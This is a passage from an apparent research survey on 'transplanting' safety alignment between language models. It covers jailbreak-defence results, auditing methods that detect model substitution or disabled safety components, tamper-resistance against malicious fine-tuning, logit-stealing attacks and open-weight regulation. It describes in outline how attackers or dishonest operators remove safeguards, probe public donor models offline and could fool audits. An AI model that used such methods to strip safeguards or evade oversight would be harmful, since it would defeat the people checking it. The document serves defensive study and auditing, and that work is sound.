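*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method. It steers two models away from words associated with danger and towards words associated with refusal. The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Dolphin, which is built on Llama 3 but lacks the same safety alignment. On a fixed set of prompts, steering lowered attack success from 38.5% to 31.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 52.0% to 29.5% for Dolphin. Attacks therefore succeeded less often against Dolphin with steering than against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without it.

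This is weak evidence that steering can replace native alignment. The study appears to be a small course project, its figures for the undefended models change by several points between experiments, and it doesn't report a separate over-refusal rate for steering. Wong and colleagues also write that the aligned model was safer under every defence, which contradicts their steering result.

Borrowed alignment did worse than native alignment on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. With *ALIGNBEAM*, the base model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmless answers to 30% of them, compared with 62% for the developer's own instruct version without a donor. Borrowed alignment can match native alignment on openly harmful questions, as EnchTable did with its specialist models. The difference seems to appear when a model has to recognise a disguised request.

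Native alignment in these small models is a weak standard for comparison, however. The instruct version of Qwen3.5-4B failed against nearly every conversational attack, and adaptive attacks against the four aligned models in the *BarrierSteer* table succeeded on 62% to 74% of prompts. An added defence can therefore be worthwhile even for a model with its own safety training.

### Which transplants have faced an attacker who adapts?

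Constitutional adapters have, at least against automated attackers that respond to the model's replies. For most other transplants, the main safety results come from fixed prompts:

- The robustness checks in *ALIGNBEAM* vary the random seed and the prompt format, but include no adaptive attacker.
- Proxy-tuning, Nudging, weak-to-strong decoding, Command-V and PRISM all used fixed prompts, and weak-to-strong search had no safety test.
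- SafeDecoding did face GCG prompts, but these always worked against the undefended Vicuna model, which suggests that the search had targeted that model and not the combined system.

This gap matters because many donors are public models. An attacker who knows or guesses which donor an operator uses can download it and look for harmful requests it fails to recognise, without sending any suspicious prompts to the combined system. A realistic test would let the attacker do this first.

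## How can an outsider check that it is present and working?

An operator can inspect every part of a combined system, but a customer or regulator usually sees only its answers. Before relying on a transplant, an outsider needs to know three things:

- Is the added component running?
- Is it the version that someone tested?
- Does the combined system behave as the operator claims?

To check that the component is present and working, an outsider needs tests of the recipient and donor together, with the settings in use. A safety report on the recipient alone doesn't help, because the testers ran it without the component. A report on the donor alone doesn't help either, because a recipient that strongly favours complying can outweigh the donor's refusal. Adding a donor can even make an aligned recipient less safe, as ALIGNBEAM did on WildJailbreak.

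### What each method leaves to inspect

| Method | What an auditor could inspect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Logit offset | The logits of all three models at every token | Whether the system added the offset before choosing the token |
| Nudging, weak-to-strong decoding | A record of which model wrote each token | Whether the record is accurate |
| Weak-to-strong search | The rejected drafts and their scores | Whether the large model really wrote those drafts |
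| Steering vector | The stored vector, its layer and its strength | Whether the system added it during a given run |
| Weight difference | The difference and the edited weights | Whether the operator is serving the edited weights |

An auditor with the recipient's weights can check some of these records. In Nudging, for example, the donor should write a word only where the recipient's top probability is below the threshold. The auditor can run the finished answer through the recipient and check whether that was true for each of the donor's words.

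A weight difference is the easiest component to check because it can't be switched off while the edited model is loaded. A steering vector is easy to check as a file, but the answer contains no separate sign that it was applied.

### Measuring the correction

One quantity an auditor could use is the KL divergence between the combined system's next-token probabilities p and the recipient's probabilities q:

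KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In the earlier two-token example, the full-strength offset raised the probability of "Sorry" from 18% to 92%, which gives

0.92 × ln(0.92 / 0.18) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 / 0.82) ≈ 1.3 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. At half strength, where "Sorry" reached 62%, the divergence would be about 0.5 nats. Swapping p and q would give about 1.6 nats at full strength, so a log has to include the direction of the calculation.

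If the numbers are genuine, such a log shows that something changed the recipient's predictions and by how much, but not whether the change was an improvement. A component that cut the probability of "Sorry" from 82% to 8% would also produce a divergence of 1.3 nats. The log should therefore include the probabilities of the main candidate tokens as well as the divergence.

A low divergence is also ambiguous, because the component might be off or the recipient's probabilities might already be similar without it. The log also doesn't record selection between whole drafts. In weak-to-strong search, the large model samples every token from its own unmodified probabilities, so the divergence at each token is zero even when the search completely changes the final answer.

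Very small corrections may be noise. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes such noise to floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions slightly changes the result. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues for measuring this variation in token probabilities, which can shift without changing the chosen token. An auditor could run the recipient alone several times, measure the divergence between those runs, and disregard corrections no larger than that.

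The greater weakness is that the operator writes the log. An outsider has to trust it, recompute it or find evidence in the answers.

### Detecting a different model from its answers

Researchers who study model substitution check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (model services) from three of the providers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to chosen prompts with those of known models. Some endpoints had harmfulness scores nearly twice those of the official model, and others had lower scores. Users of those endpoints would have learned little about what they were getting from a safety report on the named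 model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence.

Simple checks miss subtle changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

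Statistical tests work better if the auditor has a trusted local copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy for each prompt. They score every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then note where the provider's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, these positions should be evenly distributed when the test is repeated over many prompts.

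The tests covered providers that replaced anywhere from none to all of the answers. When the replacement model had a hidden jailbreak prompt, the detection rate averaged 86% to 90% over that range. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 5%, the rate expected from false alarms. The jailbreak result is encouraging for transplants because removing a safety component might change answers in a similar way.

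Honest providers also differ from one another, because they use different sampling settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the advertised model:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative log of the token's probability), Hₜ is its expected value under the model, and σₜ² is its variance. To account for differences in settings, the method finds the sampling temperature at which the batch's scores are centered on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote part of the batch.

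The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints serving the advertised model. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test did worst when the replacement answers came from an older release of the same model, served on its developer's own platform. When those answers were long, it never detected 10% replacement, even with 400 requests.

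One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This suggests that an auditor could use the same test to look for a transplant, although none of these papers tested one. If the component is working, the system's answers should look different from the bare recipient's but the same as those from a trusted copy of the combined system. The prompts would have to include harmful requests, because a safety component may barely change answers to ordinary ones.

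### Has it changed since the test?

A system can change the day after it passes an audit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak in 2025 and went undetected for weeks.

Chauvin and colleagues' method, B3IT, needs neither weights nor logits. The auditor searches for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The auditor records how often each token appears, then repeats the prompts later and compares the frequencies. In controlled tests, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log-probabilities,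 at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. The researchers also tried it on 131 live endpoints.

For a transplant, this test could reveal that an operator had changed the donor or weakened the correction. It couldn't show which had happened, or whether the original system was safe. If the component acts only on dangerous requests, the auditor would need to find tied prompts among them.

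### Replaying the computation

An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers by recomputing them, but numerical noise usually prevents an exact match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

Their method holds the sampling randomness constant and tolerates the remaining noise. Many systems sample by adding a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each token's logit zᵢ and choosing the token with the highest total, zᵢ + T gᵢ. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. When their tokens differ, the auditor measures how far the total for the provider's token is below the total for the expected one.

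The same calculation could check a logit offset. In the two-token example, the combined logits are 0.5 for "Sure" and 3.0 for "Sorry". Suppose T is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 1.0 and 0.2. The totals are then 1.5 and 3.2, so the system should write "Sorry". If the operator had switched off the offset, the recipient's own logits of 2.0 and 0.5 would give totals of 3.0 and 0.7, and the answer would begin with "Sure". The auditor would then record a gap of 1.7 (3.2 minus 1.5), more than numerical noise would normally explain.

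In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with single models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished 4-bit quantisation from benign noise with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and some were hard to detect when the provider and auditor used different hardware. A second version, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. But it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. This is a serious gap for a transplant, because an outsider often needs to know which model chose the words.

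Karvonen and colleagues did not test systems that combine several models. Replay also requires the weights of every model involved and the provider's sampling procedure and seeds. Without the seeds, an auditor can request answers at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could run the full system only for those requests.

Another approach is to make the provider's computation repeatable. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. Rechecking 18.56% of steps made Llama-3.1-8B's output fully repeatable. The method works for systems that always choose the top token, but ALIGNBEAM uses beam search, which may need different rules.

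### Evidence from hardware

Secure hardware can give an auditor evidence without revealing the model's weights. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program and signs a statement identifying the program's exact code. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to prove that an AI agent's answer had passed through a specific open-source safety filter. The user checks the signature, the code's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does) and a hash of the answer. These checks caught every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the signed statement or the answer. Running the system this way increased response times by 25% to 38%.

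The proof shows that the program ran, but not that its output is safe. In the same experiments, the filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could find ways around a public filter. Their system also sends requests to models running elsewhere. The hardware can prove that the program called a donor, but not what the donor's provider ran.

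*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) connects a running model to its test results. The hardware runs a benchmark on the model and signs a record that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. It later signs each answer to show that the answer came from the model with that score. The model and the test data can stay confidential. For a transplant, the hash would have to cover both models, the code that joins them and every setting.

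The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the ordinary version on a GPU, and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Their design also lets a provider test a compressed model and serve the full one, assuming the test results apply to both. That would be risky for safety claims, since compression can change a model's answers. In both systems, users also have to trust the hardware's maker.

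### Does it behave as claimed?

Even a perfect proof that the right component is running does not show that it works. Checking that requires testing the model's behaviour, and *SafeTune* shows how easily a single test can mislead. It presents a library by Seth and colleagues for measuring and repairing the loss of refusals after fine-tuning. The library averages refusal rates across seven sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and reports refusals of harmless requests separately. It also measures the model's general ability and its skill in its specialist subject.

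Benchmarks can give very different results for the same model. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.5% on HarmBench but 22.1% on AdvBench, which is usually the easier test. Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring, because *SafeTune* uses a trained judge for HarmBench and matches opening phrases for AdvBench. The choice of judge model can also matter, as the PRISM results showed.

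The table shows average refusal rates in percent for four fine-tuned models and three kinds of repair. The weight patch adds a safety task vector, while the other two repairs involve more training.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After | Weight patch | Retraining with safeguards | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
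| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

The patch worked less well after severe losses. Many of the repaired models refused more than the original model did, but the comparison doesn't include over-refusal rates. Another repair method, SCRUB, reduced a model's GSM8K score to zero, a kind of damage that refusal rates don't measure.

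After a repair to the credit-risk assistant's weights, adding a steering vector raised its general refusal rate from 93.5% to 97.5%. But the share of its answers to adversarial fair-lending prompts that used a protected attribute to justify a decision fell only from 91.7% to 83.3%.

These results come from single runs with one fine-tuning recipe, and Seth and colleagues did not test long conversations. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for monitoring a model after release. The test checks for changes in the model's behavior as answers arrive, and the auditor sets how much change to tolerate. It detected shifts in toxicity and translation quality using hundreds of prompts.

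### What different kinds of access allow

| Access | Is the component running? | Is it the tested version? | Does it behave as claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Compare answers with those of a trusted copy, if one exists | Watch for changes since the test | Run benchmarks on the live system |
| Logits | Calculate the KL divergence, if the operator supplies both sets | Compare with logits recorded during the test | Also measure the probability of refusing |
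| Weights and settings | Replay live answers | Check hashes and replay live answers | Run benchmarks with the component on and off |

Partial logits may not be enough for this check. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens and Anthropic's gave none. When Mei and colleagues restricted their calculation to the top 20 tokens, the detection rate for one substitute model fell from 69% to 8% on long answers. Most of the evidence of another model was in tokens to which the advertised model assigned very low probability.

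An auditor who has the weights can run the strongest tests, but having a copy doesn't prove that the operator is serving the same model. The auditor still has to replay answers from the live system or rely on secure hardware.

### What a deployer would need to publish

The experiments suggest what a useful public record would contain. The list below is an inference from their results, not a published standard:

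- The exact versions of all the models, with their hashes and system prompts, since ALIGNBEAM's refusals depended partly on the donor's safety prompt.
- The strength of the correction, and any rule for changing it during a conversation.
- The depth of the correction, meaning which layers or how many tokens it affects. Six mixed tokens were too few for DeepSeek-Math.
- The judge that chooses between answers, if there is one, and the judge that scored the tests.
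- The fallback behaviour, including whether the system answers without the donor if the donor fails, and what it does when the recipient's tokeniser splits a donor token.
- Results with the component on and off, using the same prompts and judge. These should cover harmful requests, similar harmless ones and the system's actual work, with enough repeated runs to show the random variation.

Publishing the donor's name would also make the system easier to attack. A deployer could instead publish only hashes of the models and settings, and give the files to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then confirm that the tested files match the published hashes. *Attestable Audits* describes signed answers that could show that the live system uses those files.

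## What does it imply for releasing model weights?

Once a model's weights are released, anyone can run it with or without a donor. How much a transplant can improve the model's safety therefore depends on who runs it and what they want from it.

### Cooperative and uncooperative weight-holders

A developer could publish a donor and tested settings alongside a model's weights. If a hospital wants a safe system but finds that fine-tuning has weakened its medical model's refusals, it could use them to fix the problem without training anything. ALIGNBEAM, for example, made a medical model's answers to harmful requests considerably safer.

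A transplant doesn't prevent misuse by someone who controls the weights. A fraudster who downloads the model to write scam messages can run it without the donor. The operations that strengthen refusals can also weaken them, as Wang and colleagues found with Command-V.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and can only send text, so a host that adds a donor also constrains its malicious users. This matters more for very large models. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* puts Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes and would need nine servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they would still need three servers. Few fraudsters own such hardware, so most would need a host, but they could look for one that adds no donor or use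 a smaller model on a laptop.

### What an operator can undo

Operators can easily undo a transplant by no longer running the donor, no longer adding the steering vector, or reloading the weights from before the patch. A cooperative operator can therefore weaken a correction that causes too many refusals of harmless requests, but a transplant can't restrain an uncooperative operator. A developer could add a weight difference before publishing, so that no unpatched version is in circulation, but later fine-tuning could still remove the refusals.

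Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, and that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails with minimal effort. A company that serves a closed model can correct a flaw for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version or a donor, but the old copies keep working, and the people who install the repair will mostly be those who never intended harm.

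### Does publishing the base and aligned versions together add risk?

Developers often publish both a base model and an aligned version of it. One objection is that comparing the two shows what alignment changed, which could help someone defeat it. The usual reply is that fine-tuning is already an easy way to defeat alignment. Qi and colleagues, for example, undid most of a chat model's safety training with only 100 harmful examples.

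To test the objection, the pair has to be compared with each model on its own. Let R be the most harm that someone with a fixed budget could do with the published files. The risk added by the pair is then

R(both) − max(R(base), R(aligned))

Cheap fine-tuning makes R(aligned) high, and R(base) may be high too because a base model has had no safety training to remove. So the difference is probably small for models that an ordinary user can fine-tune. It could be larger for a model with trillions of parameters, which few people have the hardware to train. A developer could measure the difference before release by giving separate test teams the same budget and either the base model, the aligned model or both.

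Comparing the two versions also reveals the safeguard less precisely than the objection assumes, because the difference between them combines refusals with everything else the model learned from alignment. Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions in that difference that affected only safety.

If the aligned model has been specially trained to resist tampering, publishing an unprotected base model alongside it would defeat much of the purpose of that training, since an uncooperative user could start from the base model instead. This is a reason to withhold or protect the base model, whether or not anyone compares the two models.

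Withholding base models would also take some tools away from cooperative deployers.

| Method | Would it work if developers published only aligned models? |
|---|---|
| Nudging, weak-to-strong decoding, ALIGNBEAM | Yes as far as the donor is concerned, though most experiments used base models as recipients |
| RESTA | Yes, since the operator makes the unsafe copy from the aligned model |
| Proxy-tuning, weak-to-strong search | No, they also need the small model's untuned original |
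| Chat vector | No, it is the difference between the two versions |
| EnchTable | No, it also needs the specialist's base model |

Ending paired releases would also hinder research, because Zong and colleagues needed matched pairs to find out which weights are responsible for refusals. The case against paired release looks weak for a model of modest size with ordinary safety training. If a model has seriously dangerous abilities, whether to publish either version matters more than whether to publish both.

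### Testing the worst version of a model

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer should find out what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process it called malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

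This kind of test measures capability rather than willingness to answer, so a donor can't improve the result. But because it compares new releases with existing models, every release can pass by adding only a little, while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed limit on dangerous capability would avoid this, although developers would have to agree on where to set it.

A worst-case test can also go out of date, because people can combine old weights with newer models and tools. For example, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues found that small reasoning donors made a much larger model better at mathematics. Direct fine-tuning helped even more, so a thorough fine-tuning test may already cover much of what a donor could add, but only if the testers' training data is as good as what becomes available later.

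### Filtering data and resisting tampering

Developers can try to make the weights themselves less dangerous, for example by removing documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining so the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with text related to biological threats, training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer.

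Filtering has an advantage over refusal training because it leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge, so it would do little about scam messages, which take only ordinary writing skills.

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that already has the knowledge or refusals in question. In a typical version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the attack fails. If a(θ) stands for the weights θ after a simulated attack a, training looks for weights that minimise

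average over a of L_safety(a(θ)) + λ L_ability(θ)

L_safety is high when the attacked model gives harmful answers, L_ability is high when the original model does ordinary tasks badly, and λ sets the balance between them. The weakness is that the average covers only the attacks the developer simulated.

A defence's measured resistance to fine-tuning has often depended on the details of the test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined two well-known defences and found that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure, even shuffling the training examples, could defeat a defence that had seemed durable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) states a related problem in its title, that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training.

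*TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in this field, because papers use different attacks, threat models and metrics. It offers a shared set of tests and applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models with added defences. The attacks cover direct fine-tuning, fine-tuning on jailbreaks and the use of several languages. A separate category covers harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens safety.

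A defence that makes an attack harder or more expensive can still be worth having. It may stop people with little money or skill, and a developer can report roughly how much training it withstood. But a model that resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning may not resist 10,000, and an attacker can train for longer than the developer tested.

### Log-probabilities as a partial release

A provider that keeps its weights private still has to decide how much its interface reveals. Full log-probabilities would let a cooperative customer apply proxy-tuning to whole answers. Without them, Liu and colleagues could correct only a single token of GPT-3.5's output. Full log-probabilities would also help auditors check whether a provider has substituted a different model, since their tests can become much weaker when the interface shows only the most likely tokens.

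Logits can also reveal part of the model. The final matrix turns an activation vector into a much longer list of logits, so the lists follow a pattern that reflects the matrix. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this pattern in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final matrices of two small OpenAI models, up to certain symmetries, for less than $20. The attack recovered only one layer of each model, which is far from copying the whole model. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

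Providers also worry about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits that Anthropic introduced in October 2026, including one on changing the conversation history. Such limits could also block some transplants, such as nudging, which needs the large model to continue an answer that another model has partly written.

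A provider could offer full log-probabilities only to auditors. Or it could let customers choose from approved donors and apply the correction on its own servers, so that customers get the corrected answers without seeing the log-probabilities.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, who is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's summary of its guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

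The Act exempts providers of open-source models from two of these duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators and supplying information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A model with open weights does not qualify if its licence restricts what users may do. Providers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

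The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. It calls for safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and takes into account how the provider will release the model. A donor that users can leave out would not meet this standard for downloadable weights, though it might for a model that the provider serves itself.

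Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop the provider from distributing the weights, but it could not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

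### A compute test for systems built without training

The European Commission's (2025) July guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that this criterion applies only to downstream companies, and that their duties as providers cover only the modification.

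Almost no transplant would come close to that threshold. Proxy-tuning with models that someone else has already trained uses no training compute at all. The constitutional adapters did need training, and a common estimate of its cost is six operations per parameter per token. One pass through 45 million tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

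The control adapter roughly doubles this. If a modifier can't estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 15,000 times the compute that one pass for both adapters would take.

The criterion measures the work that went into a change, but a transplant can change a model's behaviour a great deal with very little work. Transplants may still fall under the rules. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that whether a change is significant depends on a case-by-case assessment. A regulator could therefore look at behaviour directly, for example by comparing the system's answers to harmful requests with and without the added component.

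The type of transplant may also matter. Adding a weight difference modifies the recipient, but an operator who runs a donor next to an unedited recipient has arguably modified neither model and has instead built an AI system out of two. In that case, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developers remain responsible for their models, and the company that integrates them is responsible for the system. This seems reasonable for a hospital with a borrowed donor, since only the hospital can test the combination.

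### The United States

US policy has mostly favoured letting developers publish weights. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended monitoring the risks of open weights instead of immediately restricting their release. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, weighed the danger that other countries would use American models for military and intelligence purposes against the benefits of closer cooperation with allies.

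A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of some advanced model weights, but it exempted published ones. The department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule.

The current system of pre-release testing also leaves out American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that a framework shown to companies on 4 August provides for voluntary government testing only of closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. People familiar with the framework said that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities advanced sharply. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to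 publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered.

The exemption is hard to justify because nobody can recall published weights, and testing before release matters most for a model that its developer can't fix afterwards. A partial defence is that open-weight models usually trail closed ones, so testing the leading closed models can give the government some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do months later. Those tests won't reveal the weaknesses of a particular open-weight release, however.

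Any American licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### China

China's policy affects deployers elsewhere because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples.

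On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a large model would need an export licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on major public evaluations at the time of export. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including Kimi K3, which is above the parameter threshold, but it would cover a new model of the same size.

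Open-source releases could continue under automatic licences, which China's commerce ministry says it would grant more or less as soon as a developer applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The ministry also proposed a complete ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If China later refused licences for new weights, foreign deployers might have to rely on APIs for its newest models. They could still use some methods that exchange text, but not steering vectors or weight differences.

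One requirement, that exporters register transfers of the listed technologies, took effect immediately. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites state media as saying that both companies could take their models abroad. However, registration is not a licence, and the ministries were taking comments on the draft until 15 November.

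Commentators broadly agree that Beijing is keeping the option to restrict open-weight models. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the government is making clear that it could cut off the supply of models, but is not doing so. Webster reached a similar view earlier, in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve every user themselves. Webster thinks that cyber threats to Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a future crackdown than domestic dissent.

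### The arguments for open release and for restriction

Supporters of open release point out that companies can run these models on their own hardware, adapt them and avoid depending on one supplier. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) calls open weights an important part of a strong American AI ecosystem. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to that leadership. Open release also helps safety research, because outside researchers could not have copied neurons, translated refusal directions or added weight differences without access to the weights.

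Those who want more restrictions argue that the same access lets people remove safeguards, and that no company can then monitor those people or cut them off. Dangerous abilities may also reach open-weight models soon after they appear in closed ones. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that governments are promoting open models while leaving significant risks largely unaddressed.

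Much of the disagreement is about how much a release adds to what people can already obtain. If similar weights are available from another country, one government's ban mainly hurts its own developers. But if a model is the first to offer a dangerous ability without supervision, delaying its release by even six months could give defenders time to fix vulnerable software. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

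The two sides also agree on more than they appear to. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), who heads a company that sells closed models, opposes a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The two sides could still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and who should test for them.

Transplants strengthen one part of the case for releasing weights, because they make it cheaper for a careful deployer to repair a model that refuses too little. They don't address deliberate misuse, so a published donor isn't evidence that a dangerous model is safe to release.

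### Which norms does the evidence support?

Experiments on transplants cannot settle several of the proposals in this debate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release instead of treating models as simply open or closed, along with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Both proposals depend on judgements about competition, security and who should have access to powerful technology.

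The experiments support some narrower norms, though these are inferences, not rules stated in any of the papers. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should test the model without any removable safeguard and after serious attempts at fine-tuning. If the model is safe enough to publish under those conditions, also providing a donor with tested settings would help cooperative deployers. Those settings need testing on each recipient, since ALIGNBEAM reduced the safety of some models that already refused well.

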